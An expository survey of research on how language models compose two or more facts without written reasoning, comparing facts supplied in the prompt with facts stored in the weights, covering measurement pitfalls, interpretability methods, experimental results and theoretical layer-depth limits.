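# Composing facts supplied in context versus facts stored in model weights

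## Facts in the prompt, facts in the weights, and how composition is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. It can get a fact from the prompt, which is the text it is given, or from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Most facts in the weights come from pretraining, the long first round of training on a very large body of text. Researchers can add others by fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round.

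Some questions require two facts to answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it requires looking up the song's performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a hop, and John Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) represents such an answer as g(f(x)), where x is the song, f is "performer of", g is "spouse of", and f(x) is the bridge entity.

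Combining two facts is easy for a model when it writes out the steps before answering (chain-of-thought). It is harder when the model must combine them internally without writing any steps, which is called latent composition. Models usually succeed at latent composition when both facts are in the prompt, but they often fail when they must recall both from their weights, even though they can state each fact on its own.

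With two facts and two places to keep them, the question has four versions.

| Where the facts are | What the prompt contains | What the model must recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the prompt | John Lennon performed "Imagine". John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | Nothing |
| Both stored | Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | The performer, then the spouse |
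| First in the prompt, second stored | John Lennon performed "Paper Harbour". Who is the spouse of the performer of "Paper Harbour"? | The spouse |
| First stored, second in the prompt | John Lennon's piano tuner was Edda Marsh. Who was the piano tuner of the performer of "Imagine"? | The performer |

The song in the third row and the piano tuner in the fourth had to be invented, because a model that has stored both facts about "Imagine" still has them whatever the prompt adds. This also makes the first row a poor test of reading, since the model could ignore the prompt and answer from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every entity in the prompt an invented name. It also includes a condition with the real names, but there each fact is available from both the prompt and the weights, rather than one fact from each.

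### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-specialists. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in one Llama model), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to choose the next token, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce another.

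Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between positions: the hidden state at one token can draw on the states of earlier tokens, though never on later ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both add their output to what was there before, so that for token i at layer l

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the hidden state, a is the output of attention and m the output of the feed-forward part.

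When a fact is in the prompt, attention can retrieve it from its position there. A fact stored in the weights has to be recalled from them, and most of the evidence suggests that the feed-forward layers do this. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which the model combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single feature at the second token, and a feed-forward layer responds to that feature by adding associated facts, such as that he plays basketball.

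The rule has exceptions. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject of a factual sentence, making the right answer less likely. They then restored one component at one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. In GPT and Llama models, most of the recovery came from early feed-forward layers, but in models built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more.

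The most important feature of this design for two-hop questions is that the layers run in a fixed order, once for each token the model writes. If the model first writes "John Lennon", the name becomes part of the text, and the model can use every layer again to look up the spouse. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both lookups in a single pass, with the second in a later layer than the first.

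Researchers who want to see whether this happens rely mainly on two methods. One is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It applies the unembedding step to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though the model had to commit itself there:

readout at layer l = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

where W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling before that step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues show a readout for the token "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. In two-hop work one looks for the bridge entity in the same way. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, take the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their score for recall is the log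 probability that the readout gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

The logit lens can mislead by ranking a token highly when later layers don't use it, or by missing an entity that the hidden state holds. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found bridge entities in early layers where they were not among the top tokens. They moved the hidden state into a second prompt designed to make the model describe whatever entity the state encodes.

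That move is a form of patching, the other main method, in which researchers replace a hidden state with one from elsewhere and observe the output. The standard experiment takes three runs. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state was sufficient to carry the difference, and if it stays "Rome", the difference lay elsewhere.

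Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, combined the two methods in a small transformer trained from scratch. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the bridge entity appears. They then replaced the hidden state there with a state for the same entity, taken from a different fact, and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. As a control, they put random noise in the same place, because an answer that stayed the same even with noise would not have depended on that state. Biran and colleagues use a variant called back-patching, which moves a state from a later layer to an earlier one within the same prompt, giving the model more layers in which to finish the computation.

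### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure of failure in 2022, in work on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their compositionality gap counts only the questions whose single facts the model answers correctly, and it is the share of those questions that the model gets wrong when it has to compose the facts:

gap = 1 − (composed questions right ÷ questions with both single facts right)

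Suppose a model is tested on 200 two-hop questions, and for 100 of them it can answer both of the underlying single-fact questions. If it answers 40 of those 100 two-hop questions correctly, the gap is 60%. The other 100 don't count, because a wrong answer there may only mean that the model lacks one of the facts.

Comparisons between papers depend on the denominator, since the same 60 failures are only 30% of all 200 questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick's written definition appears to divide by all questions, but the gap they plot uses the earlier, smaller denominator. That gap fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to 39% for one with 405 billion, across four tasks that include arithmetic and translation as well as facts.

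### What a test has to rule out

A model may fail to combine stored facts because it doesn't know one of them, so a test must first rule this out. Detkov and colleagues count a chain of stored facts for a given model only if the model answers each fact correctly on its own. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, report that the failure persists in models with 97% accuracy on single facts. If 3% of the facts are missing, at most about 6% of the two-hop questions can lack one, so missing knowledge cannot be the main cause.

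The test must also keep the model from writing out its reasoning, or it measures a different ability. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation that writes reasoning before it answers. They caution that OpenAI discloses too little about o4-mini to say exactly why it did better. A model told to answer directly may still write out its reasoning. In their fine-tuning experiments on models with public weights, Balesni and colleagues also restricted the output to the tokens of possible answers, and they checked that correct replies did not contain the bridge entity.

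Reasoning cannot be turned off in some models, so Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models out of their tests on real-world facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt included Google's Gemini 3 Pro by writing the beginning of its reply and marking as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. Greenblatt acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

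Tests with facts in the prompt need distractors. If the prompt contains one song, one singer and one spouse, a model can pick the only name that fits without following any chain. Balesni and colleagues put the two facts among ten other pairs of the same kind, in random order. Detkov and colleagues use 16 decoy chains with the same relations as the real one, so that every decoy ends in an answer of the right type.

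Distractors also set the chance level, the score that guessing among plausible answers would give. With 16 decoys and one real chain, picking an ending at random is right about 6% of the time. The two-hop test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) involves three people and their birth years, so guessing scores 33.3%. Questions about the real world have no fixed list of options, but a model can still score points by guessing a common answer. Greenblatt therefore chose question templates for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

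A high chance level changes how to interpret a gap. In the earlier example of 40 right answers out of 100, suppose the model picks at random among three options whenever it fails to compose. It would get about 33 right even if it never composed. A score of 40 is then consistent with composing on 10 questions and guessing on the other 90, although the measured gap is still 60%.

The hardest thing to exclude is shortcuts, which let a model reach the right answer without the bridge entity. For example, it may remember a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues look for such links by deleting parts of the question. If a model completes either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, they discard the question for that model. Detkov and colleagues remove chains in which the database Wikidata directly links two entities that are two or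 more hops apart, and chains in which an entity's name reveals a later one. The second filter is useful for chains like one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's, which runs from the Toyota Alphard to the company Toyota to its headquarters in Toyota. A model could get that right by copying the first word.

Greenblatt adds a subtler case. A question about the birthday of the 17th US president needs only one real lookup, although it looks like two hops, because the phrase "17th US president" is so often used to introduce Andrew Johnson that it is almost a second name for him.

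### Synthetic and natural facts

Inventing the facts avoids most of these problems. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about made-up people and places, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. No pretraining document links Russ to Showing, so a model that correctly names the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing any steps must be doing something other than remembering the answer. The experimenter can also control whether the two facts ever appear together.

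Models don't learn synthetic facts the way they ordinarily learn facts. A few hundred invented facts, taught briefly at the end of training, may not be stored in the weights the way facts from pretraining are, so if a model fails to compose them, the cause may be how they were taught. This problem mostly disappears when the facts are in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to be trained on them.

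The model learned natural facts in the usual way, but nobody can search a pretraining corpus well enough to be sure that it never contained the composed answer, and real-world questions do turn out to contain shortcuts. Success with synthetic facts is therefore better evidence of composition than success with natural ones. But if a model can state two natural facts and still cannot chain them, that is stronger evidence that it struggles with composition than a failure with synthetic facts, because any shortcuts in the question would only have helped it.

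Both Zhang and colleagues and Karmim and colleagues train models from scratch, which lets them control all of the training data. This approach again sacrifices realism. Zhang and colleagues' model has eight layers and takes symbols instead of sentences as input, so it is very different from a commercial model.

Stored facts also have a direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse, the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". For example, a model taught that Russ's spouse is Hay may be unable to say whose spouse Hay is. Researchers running a two-hop test must therefore train the model on each fact in the direction the question uses, or a failure to reverse one fact will look like a failure to compose two.

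## The same kind of question answered from the prompt and from memory

The most direct way to compare the two sources is to ask a model the same kind of question with and without the facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues did this with facts from Wikidata. They chose 30 relations that have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They then built 200 chains of each length from one to six hops by moving at random from one popular entity to another. One of their two-hop questions is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*.

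In the memory test, the models received only the question. In the prompt test, they also received the facts under invented names, along with the 16 decoy chains. The models had to answer without written reasoning in both tests.

On two-hop questions, three openly released models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 100% correctly when the facts were in the prompt and 37% to 64% correctly from memory. Since the memory test includes only facts the model knows, the memory scores correspond to a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%.

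Models can follow longer chains when the facts are in the prompt, but they still fail as the chains grow. With the facts in the prompt, all three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops. Kimi then fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek fell to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. From memory, no model scored above 12% at four hops or more. Kimi's 58% at five hops in the prompt is within the range of the three models' scores at two hops from memory.

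In both conditions, later hops reduce accuracy more than earlier ones. If the model that scored 64% on two hops from memory had kept 64% of its accuracy with each further hop, it would have scored about 26% on four hops (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64), more than twice the highest score any model reached. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi kept 82% of its accuracy going from three hops to four, 72% from four to five and only 50% from five to six. One would expect this pattern if successive lookups have to share a fixed number of layers. In the prompt condition, the pattern could also arise because the model has more text to search as hops are added, since a two-hop question comes with 34 facts, counting the decoys, and a six-hop question with 102.

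Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt under their real names, with real decoys, so that the models could use both the prompt and memory. At six hops, the models scored between 36% and 71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. This is more than the two sources would give if they worked separately, since a model that solved 29% of chains from the prompt and, independently, 6% from memory would solve about 33% in total.

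Several things could explain the extra success. A model might recall some hops and read others, use what it knows to reject decoys, or keep track of familiar names better than invented ones. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

### The same documents in the prompt or in training

The Wikidata facts entered the models' weights during pretraining, in forms and quantities that the experimenters couldn't control. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by inventing the facts. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing these facts or put the same documents in its prompt.

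For each question, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to several wrong ones. The prompt didn't list any of these answers as options. The model generated no text, so it couldn't reason in writing.

Some of the tests involve only one fact, used in a different direction from the one the model learned. The largest difference came from one of these tests, which used fictional celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' work on the reversal curse. For one group of celebrities, every training example put the name before the description, such as Daphne Barrington's name followed by the film she directed. For another group, some examples put the name first and others the description. The test gave a description from the first group and compared four possible names, so guessing would score 25%.

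With all 3,600 training examples in the prompt, Gemini was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning on them, it scored close to zero, well below chance. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always gave the highest probability to names that had followed a description in training, whatever the description was. The correct names had never appeared in that position. The score therefore reflects a strong bias toward certain names as well as a failure to reverse the fact, and it probably understates how much the model had learned about these celebrities.

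The prompt's advantage was smaller when the facts were comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each of the hundred facts appeared in ten training articles. The model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp, so chance accuracy was 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words made the prompt harder to use. When they replaced the names in the celebrity test with nonsense, accuracy from the prompt dropped considerably.

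Syllogisms are closer to two-hop questions. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp, with glon as the bridge. The training set had 69 such pairs of statements. For each test question, the researchers scored six conclusions, which used "all", "some" or "no" with the two terms in either order. Guessing would therefore be right about 17% of the time. Gemini did better than that after fine-tuning, and much better still with the statements in its prompt.

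The success after fine-tuning may not have required much logic. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might assign a high probability to "All X include Z" only because the words are associated. Relying on word association works for some syllogisms but not for most. For example, the conclusion no longer follows if "some" replaces "all" in both statements.

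The fine-tuned model also had an advantage over a model that learns the facts separately, because both statements appeared in the same training example. Balesni and colleagues found that models can compose invented facts when they appear together in training. Even so, putting the statements in the prompt produced better results on the syllogisms than fine-tuning did.

The largest of the datasets describes a system of categories. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". A model that has read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. They spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. The wrong answers used properties of other categories, so the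 model couldn't eliminate them by their wording.

The prompt helped somewhat even on rephrased facts from the articles, and much more on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals, unlike in the celebrity test. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. If a model is trained on "birds include eagles" but not on "eagles are a type of bird," training it on "eagles have wings" as well gives it a second way to associate eagles with birds.

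The prompt hardly helped when the articles gave only one fact about a category, which broader category it belongs to. The model had to infer everything else from that fact, as if it had read only that a wren is a bird and had to work out that wrens have wings. These questions overlap with the syllogisms, but the model has fewer other facts to help it.

The way the researchers built the prompts may also have contributed. Gemini did worse as prompts grew longer, so they included only a random eighth of the documents for the largest datasets, which would be about 275 of the 2,200. If only one article stated the crucial fact about a category, the prompt would have omitted it seven times out of eight. This sampling gave the prompted model less information than the fine-tuned model received, so it can't explain why the prompted model did better on the other questions.

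Lampinen and colleagues ran a smaller test on procedures rather than facts. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modeled on taking a derivative, and tested models on combinations of rules that the examples had not included. With only a few examples, models generally did better when the examples were in the prompt than when they were used for fine-tuning. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while adding more to the fine-tuning data kept improving results.

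The advantage of the prompt also depends on how well the model can find and use facts in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse on some of the category questions, including syllogisms, with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can give the missing answers from memory if its training data states them. Ordinary fine-tuning had stored the facts, but the model could not draw these inferences from them. When the researchers used a model to write out further inferences and added these to the fine-tuning data, accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the same level as when the facts were in the prompt.

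### A lookup table for every hop

Lampinen and colleagues' tests offer only a few possible answers, and they use a model from 2024. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to produce the answer without offering it options. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. In one condition the model had to recall the facts, and in the other the prompt contained a table for each hop, listing every possible input with its answer. For example, the table of physics prizes begins with Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen for 1901 and Lord Rayleigh for 1904.

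When the prompt included the tables and repeated both the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 was perfect at two and three hops and scored above 75% at four. From memory, it did worse than the earlier Claude Opus 4, which scored 31% at two hops and 7% at three. No model Greenblatt tested did much better than chance at four hops from memory.

Missing knowledge can't explain this. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so it should know both facts for about 99% of two-hop questions. When Greenblatt let it write out its reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly without any tables.

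The repetition complicates the comparison slightly. Attention can't look ahead, so a model that gets the tables before the question processes them without the question. A second copy lets it process the tables with the question in view, which may be one reason repetition helped. But repeating the question also improved scores from memory, and Opus 4's 31% already includes a similar aid, a string of numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The difference is therefore still large when both conditions get extra text.

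The tables also contained true facts under real names, so the model could have used its memory alongside them. But it rarely composed these facts from memory alone, so the tables must have caused most of the improvement.

### Whether the comparison is fair

In the Wikidata experiment, moving facts from the weights to the prompt also changes the names, which are real in the memory test and invented in the prompt. This could affect the comparison if invented names are easier to follow, for instance because they bring no irrelevant associations.

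Invented names probably make the prompt's advantage look smaller than it is. Lampinen and colleagues got worse results from the prompt when they replaced ordinary names with nonsense, and Detkov and colleagues' highest scores came from prompts with real names. *SynthWorlds* (2025) tests models on multi-hop questions about two matched collections of documents, one about real entities and the other about the same entities under invented names. Models did better on the questions about real entities, and giving them access to the documents reduced the gap without eliminating it.

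A prompt with decoys also narrows down the possible answers. In the Wikidata experiment, the correct answer is one of 17 chain endings in the prompt, while a model answering from memory has no such list. But guessing among the 17 would be right only about 6% of the time, so it can't account for a score of 100% at two hops.

Guessing matters more for long chains. If Kimi guesses whenever it fails to follow a six-hop chain, its 29% score implies that it follows about 25% of them. DeepSeek and Nemotron score no better than guessing on six-hop chains, so the experiment shows no advantage for them from having the facts in the prompt at that length.

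Models may answer better from the prompt because they have fewer facts to search through. Even 102 facts are very few compared with everything stored in a model's weights, and Lampinen and colleagues saw that a long prompt makes the relevant facts harder to find. But this is probably not the whole explanation, since Gemini was nearly perfect on the celebrity test with thousands of examples in its prompt. That test involves reversing single facts, however, and the two-hop results come from much shorter prompts.

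The most serious objection is that the two conditions require different operations. When a fact is in the prompt, the model can find where a name appeared earlier and copy the text next to it. Greenblatt describes the table condition as a simple algorithmic task that requires no knowledge. When the fact is in the weights, the model has no text to match and must produce the singer from the song's title. The experiments therefore vary the kind of lookup as well as the location of the facts.

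In the Wikidata experiment, both kinds of lookup work almost perfectly for a single hop, and only recall becomes unreliable when the model has to do it twice. Matching may well be easier to repeat, perhaps because it needs fewer layers, but that would explain the difference rather than make it a measurement error.

In the Wikidata chains, the bridge entity has the same name in both facts, so a model can get from one to the other by matching names, which limits how far the result extends. A harder test would call the entity "Jane Austen" in one fact and "the novelist who wrote *Emma*" in the next. Even with these objections, the experiments show a large advantage for facts in the prompt on short chains whose facts share a name. They don't show that models reason better in general about whatever is in the prompt. In the same paper, Detkov and colleagues found that models often fail at two hops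 on random graphs, even though the prompt lists every connection.

The advantage can also disappear when the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) tested models on multi-step questions while giving them correct facts that conflicted with their memory. The facts helped surprisingly little, and some models did worse than they had with no facts in the prompt. Performance fell further with more conflicting facts. The models sometimes failed to adopt the new facts and sometimes adopted them but reasoned badly. The tests included models that write out their reasoning, so the problem isn't limited to latent composition. The experiments with invented names avoid such conflicts, and Greenblatt's tables agree with what the model already knows.

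The difference between composing facts from the prompt and from memory may be changing as models get better at composing from memory. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test from September 2026, compared two OpenAI models on 24 questions without written reasoning, asking each question at least 20 times. One question starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra always got it right, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. The test had no version with the facts in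 the prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the difference remains for Astra.

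## How models chain facts in the prompt, and where they fail

A transformer needs only three layers to chain two facts from its prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained one of that size and traced what each layer did. Every prompt listed five chains and then repeated the first item of one of them. The model had to give the last item of that chain. With names instead of symbols, and two chains instead of five, a prompt would look like this:

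Ann Bob, Dee Eve, Bob Cal, Eve Fay, Ann

Here "Ann Bob" links Ann to Bob and "Bob Cal" links Bob to Cal, so the answer is Cal. The links changed with every prompt, so the model could not memorize them. Skipping the feed-forward layers barely changed its accuracy. Attention therefore does nearly all of the chaining here, whereas stored facts mostly come from the feed-forward layers.

| Layer | Position | Copies from | What the position then holds |
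|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob, in "Ann Bob" | Ann, just before it | Bob, with a record that Ann came before |
| 1 | Cal, in "Bob Cal" | Bob, just before it | Cal, with a record that Bob came before |
| 2 | The final Ann | Bob, in "Ann Bob" | Ann, plus the bridge entity Bob |
| 3 | The final Ann | Cal | Cal, the answer |

In layer 1, the second item of each pair copies the first. In layer 2, the final Ann attends to the position that copied Ann and retrieves Bob, completing the first hop. Layer 3 repeats the search with Bob and retrieves Cal, so the answer reaches the last position only in the last layer. Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query. It uses k + 1 layers for k hops, one for the initial copying and one for each hop.

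The model could have joined the two facts before it reached the question. In layer 2, Cal's position already holds a record of Bob, so the model could match that record to the Bob in "Ann Bob" and copy Ann to Cal's position. It could then get from the final Ann to Cal in a single step. This method also takes three layers for two hops, but the trained model didn't learn it.

### Distractor chains

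The model learned to guess before it learned to follow chains. After about 400 training steps, it gave the last items of all five chains roughly equal probability, so it was right at most a fifth of the time. At around 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly and soon reached 100%.

To guess this way, the model only has to distinguish last items from bridge entities. Bob is the second item of one pair and the first item of another, while Cal is only a second item. In the guessing stage, the model raises the score of every second item and lowers the score of every first item. These effects cancel for Bob, but Cal and Fay both keep high scores, so the model can't distinguish between them.

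Guo and colleagues explain the sudden improvement with a simplified model that has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, one for each step of the sequential query:

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β · w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ · w₁ · w₂, 2N)

S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

S(u, M) is the share of attention a position receives if its score is u and M competing positions score zero. w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the strengths of the initial copying, the first hop and the second hop. Because w₁ and w₂ multiply γ, increasing γ has almost no effect while the initial copying and first hop are weak. In a simulation, the error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then fell sharply as all three numbers rose together.

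Llama 2 7B also seems to guess. Guo and colleagues gave it sentences such as "[A] is a species in the genus [B]" and "The genus [B] belongs to the family [C]", with invented names, and measured the probability it gave to the right family. Adding one distractor chain halved that probability. With more distractors, the right answer remained about as likely as each wrong one.

They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one distractor chain. Afterward it gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had switched to the sequential query, which works with any number of distractors. But they didn't trace attention inside Llama, so their only evidence is that its answers are consistent with this explanation. The test also doesn't show whether the improvement transfers to new kinds of questions, only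 that it transfers to prompts with more chains.

Without fine-tuning, two newer models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, leaned toward the right answer when there were several distractors. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models are close to making the same jump.

### How many layers a chain needs

Mathematicians have proved limits on what transformers can chain, but none of these limits explains why large models fail on short chains.

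Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a single attention layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each possible mother, then asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that the layer must sometimes answer such questions wrongly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads (units that work in parallel within the layer), d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each number.

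The proof uses three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other, because a single layer combines information only once. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she must send all the professions, which takes n log₂ n bits. But each head can carry only a weighted average of what it reads, which is d numbers plus one for the total weight. If Faye's list doesn't fit, Xavier will get some questions wrong.

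A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads that each output 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the layer can carry about 66,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 5,300 people. Even for much longer lists, the minimum error rate it guarantees is at most one third.

The theorem also depends little on composition. Peng and colleagues point out that the first list hardly matters to the proof. The same argument covers a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer must appear at the last token. The theorem limits how much information one layer can carry. It doesn't extend to models with several layers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

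In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied a task where each step of the chain also needs information from the end of the prompt, so earlier positions can't prepare the answer in advance. They proved that a model with L layers can't complete L steps unless its layers get larger as the prompt gets longer. L + 1 small layers are enough, which matches the k + 1 layers of the sequential query. A single layer is also enough if the model writes out its steps.

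This result, too, has little bearing on real models. For two layers the size of Llama's, the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least 10^1200 tokens.

A transformer needs far fewer layers to follow a chain when earlier positions can compute parts of it in advance. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current symbol and takes the symbol after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last symbol is "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", the one-hop answer. The "b" before that one is followed by "c", the two-hop answer.

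They showed how to build a transformer that completes k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. All positions work at once. When every position has found where one hop leads, each can copy the result stored there, which moves it two hops from its start. The next layer moves it to four hops, and the one after that to eight.

Small transformers can learn to do this. Sanford and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 16 hops. Four-layer models managed about four hops, five-layer models managed eight, and six-layer models managed 16. Their attention patterns resembled those of the hand-built version. A sequential query would need 17 layers for 16 hops, so these models had to find a method that used fewer layers. Guo and colleagues' model didn't need to, since both methods take three layers for two hops.

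Sanford and colleagues also argue that no transformer can do much better, but their argument depends on an unproven conjecture about networks of computers. The conjecture is that the number of rounds of communication the computers need to tell one large ring from two rings half the size must grow with the logarithm of the ring's size. They also assume that the number of hops grows with the length of the prompt and that the layers stay narrow.

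By Sanford and colleagues' formula, 32 layers are enough for more than a billion hops, whereas following the links one at a time would allow only 31. Yet Kimi followed few of the six-hop Wikidata chains. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary text will produce them, and Sanford and colleagues trained their small models only on this task. A large model may also need several layers for each hop because it must interpret the words as well as follow the links.

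### Graphs with several links per item

Models that score 100% on two-hop Wikidata questions when the facts are in the prompt do badly on random graphs. Detkov and colleagues generated graphs of 50 to 60 nodes with two-letter names and an average of three neighbors each. The prompt listed every connection, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right 99–100% of the time when asked to name any neighbor of a given node in a graph, but only 9–40% of the time when asked for a node exactly two hops away. Twelve other models showed the same pattern, though the largest was thousands of times the size of the smallest.

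Accuracy dropped similarly on other questions about the same graphs. Models listed all of a node's neighbors correctly 71–100% of the time, but at two hops none gave a complete list more than 12% of the time. When asked whether one node was exactly three hops from another, they scored 49–56%, close to chance.

Some of the two-hop scores are no better than chance. In a graph of 55 nodes, about eight on average are exactly two hops from the start, so a random guess would be right about 14% of the time.

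The word "exactly" adds difficulty because it excludes any node that the model could also reach in fewer hops. The links have no direction, so the second hop can lead back to the start. But this can't explain most of the failures. A model that followed two links at random, without checking for nearer nodes, would return to the start about a third of the time and occasionally land on a neighbor of the start. It would still be right about 60% of the time, far more often than the best of the three models.

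Branching may be the larger problem. In the Wikidata chains, each relation has one answer, so the first hop produces one bridge entity. In the graphs, the first hop produces about three, and attention may copy a mixture of them to the last position. This is harmless if the question asks for any neighbor, because every name in the mixture is correct. But a second lookup could be much harder, because the mixture may not match any single node well. This explanation would fit the results, but Detkov and colleagues didn't test it.

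The graphs also require two kinds of lookup. If the prompt lists a link as "Ann-Bob", Bob's position can copy Ann, as in the three-layer circuit. If it lists the link as "Bob-Ann", Bob's position can't copy Ann, because attention can't reach later tokens. The model must instead find the earlier Ann and copy the neighbor recorded there. Models can do both lookups, since their one-hop scores are near-perfect, but two-hop questions may require combining the two kinds in any order.

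### Small models fresh from pretraining

In *Physics of Language Models*, every link has one answer, so branching can't explain the failures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The two-hop test has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, and three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. For example, the prompt might say that Ben was born in 1962 and that Dan was born in the same year as Ben. The last sentence then asks for Dan's birth year.

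Every kind of model Allen-Zhu tested scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing, except the transformers with 8 billion weights, which scored about 50%. If those transformers guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, they followed it on only about a quarter of the questions.

Even this partial success mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. With that much added text, the transformers still gave the correct birth year at least 99.5% of the time when the prompt stated it directly. Changing the wording, or asking about cities or colleges instead of birth years, didn't improve performance on two-hop questions.

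These are base models, which have only been through pretraining, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The models that scored 100% on the Wikidata chains are much larger and had further training after pretraining. No experiment varies size and further training separately on the same test, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

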